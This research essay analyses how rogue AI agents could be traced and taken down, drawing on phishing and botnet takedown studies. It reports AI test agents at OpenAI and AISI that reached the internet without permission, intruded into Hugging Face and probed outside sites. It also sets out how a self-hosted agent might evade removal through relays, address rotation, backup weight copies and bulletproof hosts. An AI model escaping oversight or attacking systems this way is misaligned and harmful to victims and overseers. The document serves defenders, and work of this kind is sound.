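Outsiders have also found agent activity in the public records of other services. TNW, a technology news site, reports that researchers searching the open web without a tip-off found two months of activity by AI agents on a public wiki. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft Azure, the cloud platform that OpenAI relies on. TNW called this evidence circumstantial. Many other companies rent machines from Azure, so the traffic's origin narrows the search but doesn't identify the customer.

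In September 2026, the AI oversight lab Transluce published similar findings from the records of a service that scans web addresses. The records showed agents using the service from at least 6 March until 16 September, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Transluce identified three attempts to probe outside websites for weaknesses, one of them against an Australian government health site, and found no evidence that they had succeeded. OpenAI confirmed all three attempts. Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken three months to inform the government. More than six months passed between the first recorded activity and Transluce's publication, compared with the nine hours that phishing defenders needed in 2018 and 2019.

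A rogue agent may also be harder to recognise than a phishing site. Anyone who opens a fake bank page can see whose login page it copies. A single request from an AI agent can look like ordinary web traffic, and many agents browse the web with their users' permission. An investigator may need a long series of requests, or the agent's own records, to identify misuse.

### The July 2026 incident as a timed case

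OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dates for the July incident, so each stage can be timed. The table uses dates from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Event | Date in July 2026 | Days since internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain access to the internet | 8 | 0 |
| Agents intrude into Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 | 3–5 |
| Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion | 16 | 8 |
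| A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | 19 | 11 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and starts containment | 20 | 12 |
| OpenAI shuts down the last related copy of the model | 29 | 21 |

Forlini reports that Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July. OpenAI's later start date marks the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems.

The intrusion had been over for six days when OpenAI's alert arrived. When a phishing site reaches a feed after nine hours, more than a third of its eventual victims have not yet been phished, so a quick takedown can protect them. By the time OpenAI knew where to look, it was too late to prevent any of the intrusion at Hugging Face, but stopping the agents could still prevent further attacks.

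The alert came about eleven and a half days after the agents first accessed the internet, but the response to it was much faster. OpenAI's tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. They did not yet know about the connection to Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, that alert came from separate activity against the company's own infrastructure on 19 July, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

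The two companies identified the source by comparing evidence. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. Its evidence also included an OpenAI server name and the same storage account. For several days each company had held part of the evidence, much as the takedown companies had in 2008. Unlike those companies, neither was withholding information for commercial reasons, since OpenAI did not know that it had anything relevant to share.

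OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same series of tests, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Another alert on 5 July led responders to an internal system that agents had compromised. The responders took the system offline and added new restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents regained internet access. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

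Counting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI took 22 days to reach the alert that led to a full response. In the *PhishTime* study's terms, this was more a failure of detection than of discovery, because staff had seen the activity but had not recognised how serious it was. More monitoring alone would not have fixed that. OpenAI's plans since then include rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a test.

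A second incident that month was detected sooner. Agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed. AISI (2026) reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The activity had therefore gone undetected for up to about three days.

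Neither incident tests the hardest part of a takedown, because both organisations controlled the tests they had to stop. OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on throughout, so once it knew the source, it could easily remove the agents without identifying a hosting provider, writing an abuse notice or waiting for a reply. The incident also doesn't exactly fit any of the three kinds of rogue AI deployment, because the agents belonged to the AI company itself. But to Hugging Face, the attack looked much like one by a self-hosted agent.

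If the agent had been self-hosted, investigators would have started mainly from Hugging Face's logs. They would then have had to trace the traffic through each service the agent had used, with help from the companies running them. One incident is not enough to tell how long that would take, but the eight days between internet access and public disclosure would have covered only the start of the search.

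Even OpenAI had trouble finding every copy on its own systems. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models involved. They later found another copy that had received little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after containment began. If an agent had spread to machines at several hosting providers, no single company could search them all, and each provider would first need a reason to look.

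## Notifying hosts and registrars

An abuse notice can give a hosting provider a reason to inspect a machine, but it is usually only a request. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, wrote that no law anywhere prescribed the contents of a phishing notice or a penalty for ignoring one. Most administrators removed phishing sites anyway, because by then they recognised the fraud. In 2003, when phishing was new, senders often got better results by complaining about the unauthorised use of a bank's logo, or even a font.

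### One notice from sender to result

Suppose a bank finds a copy of its login page on a small shop's hacked website. The bank, or a takedown company it pays, has to decide where to send the notice. Like ICANN's security committee, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), a technical report for the European Commission, recommends contacting the website's operator and the hosting provider when the site has been hacked. If a fraudster bought the domain, the report recommends contacting both the registrar and the hosting provider. It estimated that about 25% of phishing domains in the second quarter of 2021 belonged to hacked legitimate sites, so senders often have to work out which case they are dealing with.

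The shop's owner may be unreachable or may not know how to clean a server. Senders then turn to the hosting provider, which has a business relationship with the owner and can cut the site off, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a research survey by Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017). Senders often email the notice to the provider's published abuse address. The evidence for a phishing page is easy to assemble: the page's full address, a screenshot and the name of the bank.

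But recipients have limited attention for each notice. An average-sized internet or hosting provider can easily receive thousands a day, on subjects from copyright to child abuse images, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. Some recipients process notices automatically, but a person has to handle any that arrive in an unusual format. Website owners have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied how to make genuine security warnings stand out from the junk in owners' inboxes.

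After reading the notice, the provider can forward it to the shop and wait, suspend the site, or clean the server itself. Many notices stall at this stage because the abuse usually costs the provider nothing, and several companies may each wait for another to act. If the provider never acts, the sender can complain to the company that supplies the provider's network connection. This matters most with providers that make a business of ignoring notices.

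A notice about a self-hosted AI agent would probably have fewer possible recipients than one about a phishing site. The agent may have no domain name, and it would be pointless to ask an operator who deployed it on purpose to remove it. Judging from ordinary server rental, customers who rent a whole server often control all of its software, so the hosting provider might be unable to delete one program but could still disconnect the machine. If so, the sender would be asking the provider to switch off everything the customer runs there, and the provider would presumably want stronger evidence than it needs to delete a single page.

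### Experiments on whether notices work

The best evidence that notices work comes from an experiment on hacked websites that spread malware. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) took sites reported to the anti-malware organisation StopBadware over two months in autumn 2011 and randomly assigned them to receive a detailed notice, a minimal notice or none. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Minimal notices had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not improve cleanup.

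The experiment was small, with 53 notified and 45 unnotified sites, according to *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016). A simple 95% margin of error on the 17-point gap after 16 days is about 20 points, so chance could explain that gap. The 19-point gap on the first day is larger than its margin of about 16 points.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Cetin and colleagues sent detailed notices between December 2014 and February 2015 about websites infected by the Asprox botnet. In the first wave, 65% to 80% of the notified sites were clean within 16 days, compared with 35% of those not notified. In the second wave, the figures were 44% to 49% for notified sites and 26% for the others. The researchers sent the notices from a personal webmail account, a university and an anti-malware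 organisation, and found no significant difference between the three.

If this result carries over to AI, a little-known victim of a rogue agent could get a response by documenting the attack well. This inference is weaker than usual because the recipients in these experiments already knew what malware was.

Li and colleagues studied the 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Google warned visitors about all the sites in its search results, and for malware sites it also showed browser warnings and emailed the domain's listed contact. Owners who had registered with Google's service for website managers could also receive a direct message with examples of the attacker's code. Among malware sites, 82.4% of those whose owners received the message were eventually clean, compared with 54.6% of those that triggered only the other warnings. For sites hijacked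 for scams and search manipulation, the figures were 76.8% and 43.4%.

The study had no unwarned control group, and owners who register may be more attentive. But some registered owners received no message, because Google's detection systems did not always send one. After two weeks, their sites were only about four percentage points more likely to be clean than those of unregistered owners. The message itself therefore probably explains most of the higher cleanup rate among owners who received it.

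These owners were slow even with help. Among malware sites whose owners asked Google for a new check and eventually passed, half were clean within 3 days if the owner had received a message and within 8 days otherwise. More than 12% of cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the attacker's code without fixing the weakness that let it in. An agent removed from a hijacked machine could presumably return the same way.

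*INFERMAL* found no benefit from reporting phishing domains to registrars. Between August 2023 and January 2024, its researchers collected domains from three phishing feeds and reported 768 of them to 22 registrars. After appearing on a blocklist, the reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes and the unreported ones for 61.

The most likely reason is that the registrars already knew about the domains in both groups. All of the domains came from well-known feeds, and the researchers suggest that registrars subscribe to such feeds or that other people were sending notices at the same time. An extra notice would then add nothing, as with the second notice in Vasek and Moore's experiment. The researchers also excluded any domain that nobody had suspended within a month, because they used suspension as evidence that a fraudster had bought the domain. That was sensible for a study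 of where fraudsters buy domains, but it removed the neglected domains on which a notice could have made the most difference.

Hosting providers have no established feed of rogue AI agents to subscribe to, so they would probably learn something new from a first notice about one. The malware experiments therefore seem a better guide than *INFERMAL*.

### Differences between hosts

These averages hide large differences between recipients. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) measured the differences with a program that searched Twitter and Facebook for phishing pages on 17 free website builders. In a later version of the study, covering November 2022 to May 2023, the program found 31,405 pages and immediately reported each one with its address, a screenshot and the name of the impersonated organisation. The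 hosts removed only 29% of the pages, after a median of 9 hours and 43 minutes. Among phishing sites with their own domains, 77.5% came down, after a median of 3 hours and 47 minutes.

| Host | Phishing pages found | Share removed | Median time to removal, removed pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59% | 45 minutes |
| Weebly | 7,031 | 59% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| Wix | 2,338 | 65% | 2 hours 16 minutes |
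| SharePoint | 2,181 | 8% | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 8% | 12 hours 22 minutes |
| WordPress | 786 | 5% | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| Glitch | 480 | 21% | 34 hours 47 minutes |

The last column can mislead because it leaves out every page that stayed up. SharePoint's median of about five hours, for example, covers only the 8% of pages that came down.

The first three hosts answered most of the reports and followed up on them, while WordPress and SharePoint answered none. The available evidence may also have affected how hosts responded. About 24% of the Google Sites pages contained only a button that led to a phishing page elsewhere, so a screenshot would have shown nothing obviously fraudulent. Many of the SharePoint pages delivered malicious downloads rather than asking for a password.

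A self-hosted agent may have more in common with a server that criminals set up for attacks than with a fake login page. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Nappa and colleagues, who sent notices about 19 long-lived servers that infected visitors' computers. Only seven of the notices got a response, and disconnection took 4.3 days on average. In a 2011 study, researchers used personal contacts at hosting companies and got action taken on 16 of 20 machines that were running spam botnets. Both samples are tiny, and choosing long-lived servers probably skewed the first study toward slow hosts. Still, personal contacts may help where a sender's general reputation does not.

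### Who wants the site gone

Moore and Clayton compared how long different kinds of harmful website lasted. They argued from this that a site's lifetime depends more on the motivation of whoever requests its removal than on the legal penalties or the way the site is hosted.

| Type of site | Measured | Who sought removal | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the impersonated company | January 2008 | The company | 3.5 hours | 0 hours |
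| Fake escrow services | October–December 2007 | Volunteers | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Recruitment of money mules | March 2007–February 2008 | Mainly volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Reported in 2007 | Hotlines and police | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Online pharmacies | October–December 2007 | Almost nobody | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

A median of zero means most of the sites were gone before the researchers' first visit. This study counted such sites, unlike the 2007 study.

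A phishing site harms a particular company, which loses money and its customers' trust, so it has a reason to pay for removal. Money mules are people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have a real job. The websites that recruit them help criminals empty bank accounts, but the losses are spread across many banks and the sites do not use any bank's name. No bank or takedown company actively pursued these sites.

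In October 2007, one gang impersonated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, under seven domain names. All seven sites disappeared at the same time, and none had lasted more than 62 hours. The researchers believe the firm had intervened. The gang then put the same design online under the name of an invented company, Cronos Investment. With no real company to complain, the new sites lasted 214 hours on average.

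The online pharmacies and some phishing sites both used fast-flux, in which a domain name keeps switching between machines. The phishing domains lasted 96 hours on average, while the pharmacy domains lasted 1,371 hours. The hosting method can't explain the difference, since both groups used it.

The figures for child sexual abuse images may be the most surprising, because the images are illegal almost everywhere and some organisations exist specifically to get them removed. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) takes reports from the public and contacts hosting providers directly. It expected removal within hours, or a couple of days at most. At one stage British providers removed images so fast that the IWF told the police first and waited two days before contacting the provider, to leave time to collect evidence.

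But Britain hosted less than 1% of the sites. The IWF reported the rest to the authorities or a partner hotline in the host country, which then had to act. Takedown companies working for banks contacted hosting providers directly, in any country. Moore and Clayton's comparison does not control for every difference between these sites, and 54 sites that never came down raised the average for abuse images. Even so, the median for abuse images, 12 days, is far longer than the median for phishing sites that a bank knew about.

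### Contractual duties and legal deadlines

Defenders with little or no motive can still benefit if the recipient has a duty to act. Registrars and registries have had such a duty since 5 April 2024, when changes to their ICANN contracts took effect, but it covers only "well-evidenced" DNS abuse, according to ICANN's *New Report* (2024). In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations, and its enforcement led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains and the takedown of more than 350 phishing websites. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to ICANN figures repeated in NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*.

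That is about 1,000 domains a month. Lim and colleagues counted an average of about 17,000 phishing domains a month between 2021 and 2024. The periods differ, but ICANN's investigations seem to have directly reached only a small share of abusive domains. The threat of an investigation may have prompted many more suspensions that these figures don't include.

ICANN closes most abuse complaints before making a first inquiry. In February 2026, it received 912 complaints about registrars' handling of abuse and closed 745 cases at that stage (ICANN, 2026). Of 455 complaints in 2025 about registries and DNS abuse, it closed 427 before a first inquiry, and none led to a formal notice of breach. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting*, some complaints fall outside its authority and others never included evidence of abuse, so early closure doesn't necessarily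 mean weak enforcement. ICANN also knows that complaints miss some problems, and its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) describes a way to look for companies that neglect their duties without waiting for a complaint.

Hosting providers have no contract with ICANN, but national law sometimes gives them a reason to act. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a provider from liability for its customers' copyright infringement if it removes the material "expeditiously" after a valid notice. If the customer objects, the provider must restore the material 10 to 14 days later unless the dispute has gone to court. The EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce offered similar protection but included no procedure for restoring material.

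Newer laws set deadlines in hours. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives hosting services one hour to comply with a removal order from a national authority. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the person shown.

Moore and Clayton summarise some of the evidence on compliance with the older rules, which comes from deliberately false notices. In 2004, a Dutch project posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers, then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven providers removed it, taking between 3 hours and 3 days, and some had lost the first complaint. In a similar experiment in 2003, a British provider removed an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. An American provider first demanded a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers were unwilling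 to make.

The risk of liability made many providers act within days, but it did not make them check whether complaints were true. False security notices can also work. In a 2013 experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues describe, 3 of 22 hosting providers suspended a customer or warned of a hack that had not happened.

A legal deadline for acting against rogue AI agents would probably speed up removal, but it could also let a competitor shut down a company's legitimate agent with a false notice. The US copyright procedure for restoring removed material would be a poor fit, because a rogue agent's operator could object and have the agent running again within two weeks. A provider could instead keep the machine's data but leave it disconnected until an investigator had examined it. These are inferences from how the copyright rules work.

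### What a notice about an AI agent would have to prove

There seems to be no published experiment with notices about rogue AI agents, so we can also only infer how cloud companies would respond. If the agent has attacked somebody, the sender should not need to prove that AI was involved. A notice would need the network address the attack came from, the exact time and an extract from the victim's logs. The time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses, so the customer who has an address today may not have had it last week. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack, but its records would have been ample proof of an intrusion.

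Terms of service commonly forbid attacks on other people's systems, so an abuse desk could treat a notice about a rogue agent like any other hacking complaint. But providers often begin by forwarding a complaint to the customer, which is reasonable when the customer is a shop with a hacked website. Forwarding a complaint about a rogue agent could be dangerous because it would warn the operator, or the agent itself if it reads the account's email, and give them time to move the model weights elsewhere. The sender would therefore have to explain why the provider should disconnect the machine before contacting the customer. The sender should also ask the provider to preserve the data and check for other machines under the same account.

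An agent that has not attacked anybody would be much harder to report. It might rent a server, pay its bills and earn money from ordinary freelance work. The person reporting it would have to show that nobody had authorised it to run, which an outsider can rarely prove. Standard rules against hacking, fraud and spam would not cover the case. Until cloud companies add it to their terms and abuse forms, people reporting such agents may have to do as phishing defenders did in 2003 and report something the abuse desk already recognises, such as a stolen payment card.

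Providers could also have less incentive to act than they do in phishing cases. A free web host loses no revenue when it deletes a fake login page, but a provider that cuts off a customer renting many accelerators loses a lot. Moore and Clayton noted that internet providers have no incentive to annoy a major commercial customer over a dubious complaint.

For some deployments, someone has a motive like a bank's to seek a shutdown. An AI company whose weights had been stolen would want every copy shut down to protect its property and reputation, and could afford to pay specialists to send notices. The owner of a stolen key or an unprotected server also has a motive to act, but only for that account or machine.

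A self-hosted agent that runs an openly published model has no such opponent. The model's developer gave the weights away and has lost nothing, and each victim suffers only part of the harm. A large victim might pursue the agent for a while but could lose interest once the agent moved on to other targets, much as the pressure on the mule recruiters eased when they stopped using Draper's name. The task might then fall to a public body, such as a government AI institute. The IWF's experience suggests that such a body should be able to contact foreign hosting providers directly, without waiting for each country's authorities to pass on its notices.

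## Spreading a site over many machines

Disconnecting a machine removes a phishing site only if the site depends on that machine. In early 2007, about half of all reports to PhishTank concerned one gang whose sites did not depend on any single machine.

### The rock-phish design

Researchers called the gang rock-phish because it had once kept its pages in a directory named /rock. Moore and Clayton describe how it hijacked machines and installed relays on them. A relay is a program that passes a visitor's request to another server and returns the reply. The relays hid a server that held up to 20 fake bank sites at a time. The gang also bought many domain names and pointed them at the relays. When a hosting provider disconnected one relay, the gang pointed the names at another, and the links in its spam worked again.

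Over eight weeks between February and April 2007, PhishTank received 18,680 reports of rock-phish pages. Most were duplicates, because the gang varied the link from one email to the next. The pages used only 421 domains and 125 relay addresses. The sites failed completely just once, at the start of the period, when all the DNS servers for the gang's domains stopped working at the same time.

Moore and Clayton compared the number of relays that disappeared each day with the number that appeared, and did the same for domains. The correlation was 0.74 for relays but only 0.34 for domains, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two numbers rise and fall exactly together. They suggested that the gang had automated the replacement of machines but still chose and bought domains by hand, which cost money and took more effort. The correlation can't show why relays disappeared, because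 a gang that retired its own machines on a schedule would produce the same pattern.

Defenders seem not to have coordinated their removals. The correlation between the numbers of domains and machines removed on the same day was 0.14, so one explains only about 2% of the variation in the other. Registrars and hosting providers saw different parts of the operation. A registrar saw a domain name such as lof80.info, which didn't mention a bank, and a hosting provider found a relay with no bank pages on it.

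### Fast-flux

In February 2007, the same gang began testing fast-flux. Each domain name led to five hijacked machines for a short time, then to another five, so removing any one machine achieved little. Moore and Clayton counted 72 fast-flux domains that used 4,287 addresses between them, or about 60 addresses per domain.

| Measured February–April 2007 | Number | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
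| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Rock-phish relays | 125 | 172 hours | 26 hours |
| Fast-flux phishing domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |
| Fast-flux relays | 4,287 | 139 hours | 18 hours |

Fast-flux domains lasted about three times as long as ordinary sites on average, although the sample included only 57 domains. Another 15 domains, used mainly to recruit money mules, lasted 463 hours. The relays often stayed up for days because takedown companies usually ignored them. Disconnecting a few would not have interrupted the site, since thousands of machines were available.

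### Why the domain name became the better target

A gang can change its relays after sending its spam, but not the link in emails that have already arrived. If a registrar suspends the domain, every copy of that link stops working, whatever machines are behind it. Moore and Clayton concluded in 2008 that suspending the domain was the only practical way to remove either kind of site.

A suspended domain name can keep working for a while because resolvers store the answers to recent lookups. In 2007, a suspended rock-phish name could still work for most of a day at some internet providers. Suspension should work faster against fast-flux sites, because their operators have to set short storage times to keep visitors from going to old relays.

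Registrars needed time to learn how to deal with rock-phish domains. Those ending in .hk (Hong Kong) and .cn (China) lasted much longer in the first month the gang used each ending than they did later. The Austrian registry initially refused to suspend some of the gang's domains, which led to a public dispute with Spamhaus, an organisation that runs email blocklists. By January 2008, the average uptime was 70 hours for rock-phish domains and 96 hours for fast-flux domains. Both were well below the 2007 figures, although the researchers had also changed their data sources.

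The strongest evidence for targeting domains comes from Avalanche, an apparent successor to rock-phish that also used fast-flux. *Global Phishing Survey* (Aaron and Rasmussen, 2010) recorded 126,697 phishing attacks in the second half of 2009, counting each fake site aimed at one organisation as an attack, and attributed 84,250 of them to Avalanche. Avalanche attacks stayed up for 16 hours on average, compared with 63 hours for all others. The gang often put about 40 attacks on one domain, so one suspension could end them all. It also registered domains in sets with nearly identical names, which made them easy to recognise.

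The 16-hour average also reflects unusual attention, since banks, registrars and registries often worked on the same Avalanche campaign at the same time. Meanwhile, the average uptime of other phishing attacks rose from 46 hours in the first half of 2009 to 63 in the second, and Aaron and Rasmussen suggest that responders may have neglected smaller phishers. If so, Avalanche's uptime was short partly because responders did less work on other sites.

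Avalanche tested registrars and moved away from those that suspended its domain names quickly, so one slow registrar could keep it supplied. It almost never used some domain endings, including .info and .org, whose registries watched for outbreaks and suspended names themselves if a registrar failed to act.

Defenders also shut down Avalanche's network of hijacked machines in mid-November 2009, but the gang rebuilt it in about a week. In December the gang registered 959 domains, slightly more than before the shutdown, but launched only 2,952 attacks, down from 26,411 in October. By April 2010 the monthly number of attacks had fallen to 59. The shutdown may have contributed to this decline, but the gang also changed its methods, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

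### Fast-flux and domain replacement today

Fast-flux was still in use in April 2025, when government agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint warning about it. According to NSA's *Fast Flux* (2025), a typical fast-flux domain may change its address every three to five minutes. Some operators also frequently change the servers that answer lookups for the domain, a variant called double flux. Blocking individual addresses is ineffective because an address is usually out of use by the time anyone blocks it. The agencies therefore recommend detecting and blocking the domains, or redirecting their traffic to a server that defenders control.

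The advisory gives no success rates for these measures. It says that quickly telling fast-flux from legitimate activity is still difficult, because the networks that deliver popular websites also rotate addresses. Some filtering DNS services may not detect fast-flux, so the agencies tell organisations to check with their provider.

Fast-flux now seems rare among phishing domains. Between June and October 2024, Lim and colleagues checked the DNS records of phishing domains every 30 minutes. Only 117 of 2,550 maliciously registered domains, or 4.6%, changed their records, and some of those changes were moves to a new DNS provider. The paper's introduction says that 64.3% of domains updated their records frequently, but its detailed results do not support that figure.

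Malware operators still use the technique. The most detailed recent measurement is Godinho's *On the Move*, a study by the security company Bitsight that examined one fast-flux service during 2024. The service used 193 domains and 2,960 IP addresses in 73 countries, mostly on home internet connections. The IP address of a home connection often changes, so there were probably fewer hijacked machines than addresses. Of the 87 domains Godinho could classify, 44 led to command servers, the machines from which hijacked computers take their instructions, and 27 delivered malware.

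Godinho linked the service to a botnet known since at least 2016, which suggests that it had survived eight years of blocking and takedowns. But monitoring its shared name servers helped find new domains early. In February 2025, Bitsight identified a new phishing domain on the network two days after its registration. One example can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that sharing infrastructure is a weakness of the design, because customers can expose each other.

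Many operators now get a similar benefit from legitimate companies. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million domains first seen between January and May 2026. Two IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites, were each used by more than 230,000 malicious domains. Blocking such an address would probably cut off many innocent sites too. Unlike a hijacked home computer, however, Cloudflare accepts abuse notices and knows which server it relays each site's traffic to.

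Domains have also become easier to replace. Mashood and Nabeel report that 77.9% of the domains created by attackers belonged to a batch, meaning at least five domains from the same registrar on the same day. This rule is too loose to prove coordination. One registrar, GNAME, had 147,425 of these domains. If unrelated customers had registered them at a steady rate of about 135 a day over three years, nearly all would still count as part of a batch. Lim and colleagues also required similar names, and classed only 7.9% of their phishing domains as bulk registrations.

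The largest batches are more convincing. One contained 2,168 domains from a single registrar on 6 February 2026, and names within batches commonly follow patterns that a script could generate. *INFERMAL* also found about five times as many malicious domains at registrars that let customers' software register domains or create accounts automatically. Some of that difference may have other causes, but buying domains clearly no longer has to be slow manual work, as it seemed to be in 2007.

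In the first half of 2026, Quad9, a DNS service that refuses lookups of harmful names, blocked nearly 2.2 billion lookups for one cluster of domains used by a botnet of Android TV devices. Monthly lookups for the botnet's automatically generated names fell from more than 930 million in January to under 25 million in June. Over the same months, traffic to two other command domains appeared and rose to a peak. Blocking or suspending a domain works against that domain, but an operator with a supply of new names can recover quickly.

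### A command server moved in six minutes

AI may also make it faster to replace a server. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking operator who controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. The researchers obtained more than 200 logs of the operator's March and April 2026 sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for running commands. Security software had begun to block the botnet's connections, so the operator decided to move its command server.

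At 12:42 UTC, the operator gave the agent a one-line instruction to study a migration guide. By 12:48 the agent had a new server running and had fixed several errors without help. The hijacked computers took longer to return, and at 14:20, after the operator had taken a break, none had connected. The agent eventually worked out that Cloudflare was dividing the traffic between the old and new servers and told the operator to shut down the old one. All eight computers were back at 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction.

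This is good evidence that an unskilled operator can now replace a small command server very quickly. It is weaker evidence of how much AI shortened the job, because nobody timed the same operator doing it without AI. TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could have written the server's code within a day.

It was also not a response to a takedown. The old server was still running, and the operator still controlled the Cloudflare connection through which the hijacked computers reached both servers. A takedown that also closed this connection would probably have caused a longer interruption. TrendAI recommends network blocking and monitoring for attempts to reconnect after a server is removed. This should matter more when operators can replace servers quickly, since a defender who waits a day to check may find that the operator has been back for most of that day.

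### An agent's relays and the machine that runs its model

The operator in TrendAI's case moved a small program with three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes, while the AI model stayed on Google's machines. A self-hosted AI agent could similarly contact other systems through relays separate from the machine that runs its model. No study has measured how quickly such an agent could replace its relays or that machine, so the following comparison is inferred from the phishing designs and the size of model weights.

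A relay for an AI agent only has to pass on messages, most of them text. Almost any hijacked home computer or cheap rented server could do this, and an agent could replace its public addresses about as easily as a fast-flux network does, so blocking one address would have little lasting effect. Defenders also might not have a domain name to suspend.

The machine that runs the model needs enough memory, usually on accelerators, to hold the weights, the learned numbers also called parameters. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The table assumes two bytes per parameter, accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

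| Parameters in the model | Size of the weights | Accelerators needed to hold them | Time to copy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 1 | About 2 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 2 | About 19 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 gigabytes | 25 | About 4.4 hours |

These are minimum hardware requirements, since a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce quality somewhat but cut the sizes and copying times to a quarter. The largest model in the table would then need seven accelerators and could be copied in about 67 minutes. The smallest would be 4 gigabytes and could run on many ordinary computers, though perhaps slowly.

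A botnet of home computers could run many copies of a small model, so losing one machine would matter as little as losing one fast-flux relay. An agent that runs on a large model would have to find another group of connected accelerators before it could resume work. An operator could shorten the interruption by storing the weights with a second provider in advance, but the model would still need accelerators to run on, and how hard those would be to find depends on their supply.

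This makes the hidden server a better target in AI takedowns than it was in phishing takedowns. The rock-phish gang could presumably have moved the web pages on its hidden server with little trouble. Moore and Clayton noted that inspecting the relays might have revealed where the server was, but they did not try. Against an agent with a large model, inspecting them would be worth the effort. Defenders should ask a relay's hosting provider to preserve its connection records before disconnecting it, since they may lead to the model machine or at least to the next relay.

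Several copies of an agent might also share one model machine, and each copy would need a way to find it. Defenders who captured one copy could then look in it for the machine's address or domain name. Taking that machine down would stop all the copies, at least until the operator had another one running and could tell them where it was. Disconnecting the relays first would stop very little and might alert the operator.

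## Bulletproof hosting and differences between countries

Disconnecting the machine that runs an agent's model requires a willing hosting provider. Bulletproof hosts promise their customers that they will ignore or evade abuse notices. Criminals use them for servers they don't want to keep replacing, such as botnet command servers.

### Reselling space on ordinary networks

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Other companies could recognise these networks by their high share of harmful servers and block all their addresses at once. By the time Alrwais, Liao and colleagues published *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* in 2017, many bulletproof hosts were renting servers from ordinary hosting companies and reselling them. The harmful servers then share a network with legitimate customers, so blocking the whole network would do too much damage. Of 30,000 blocklisted IP addresses that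 the researchers checked in July 2016, only 50 belonged to networks known for bulletproof hosting.

Becoming a reseller was easy. The researchers applied to two hosting companies with a fake name, a fake address and a working phone number, and had servers from both within days, for $79 and $215 a month. One company checked the phone number with a text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. Many cheaper hosting companies leave their resellers to deal with abuse notices, so a notice about a bulletproof server may go to the bulletproof host itself. A defender would do better to send the notice to the company that owns the wider network.

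The researchers also bought hosting from bulletproof services. In three cases, the service moved them to different addresses after blocklists caught the old ones. A site can keep its domain name through such a move. Domain names that the researchers tracked from one suspect address block to another survived for 6.7 months on average, but this group excludes names that came down before they could move.

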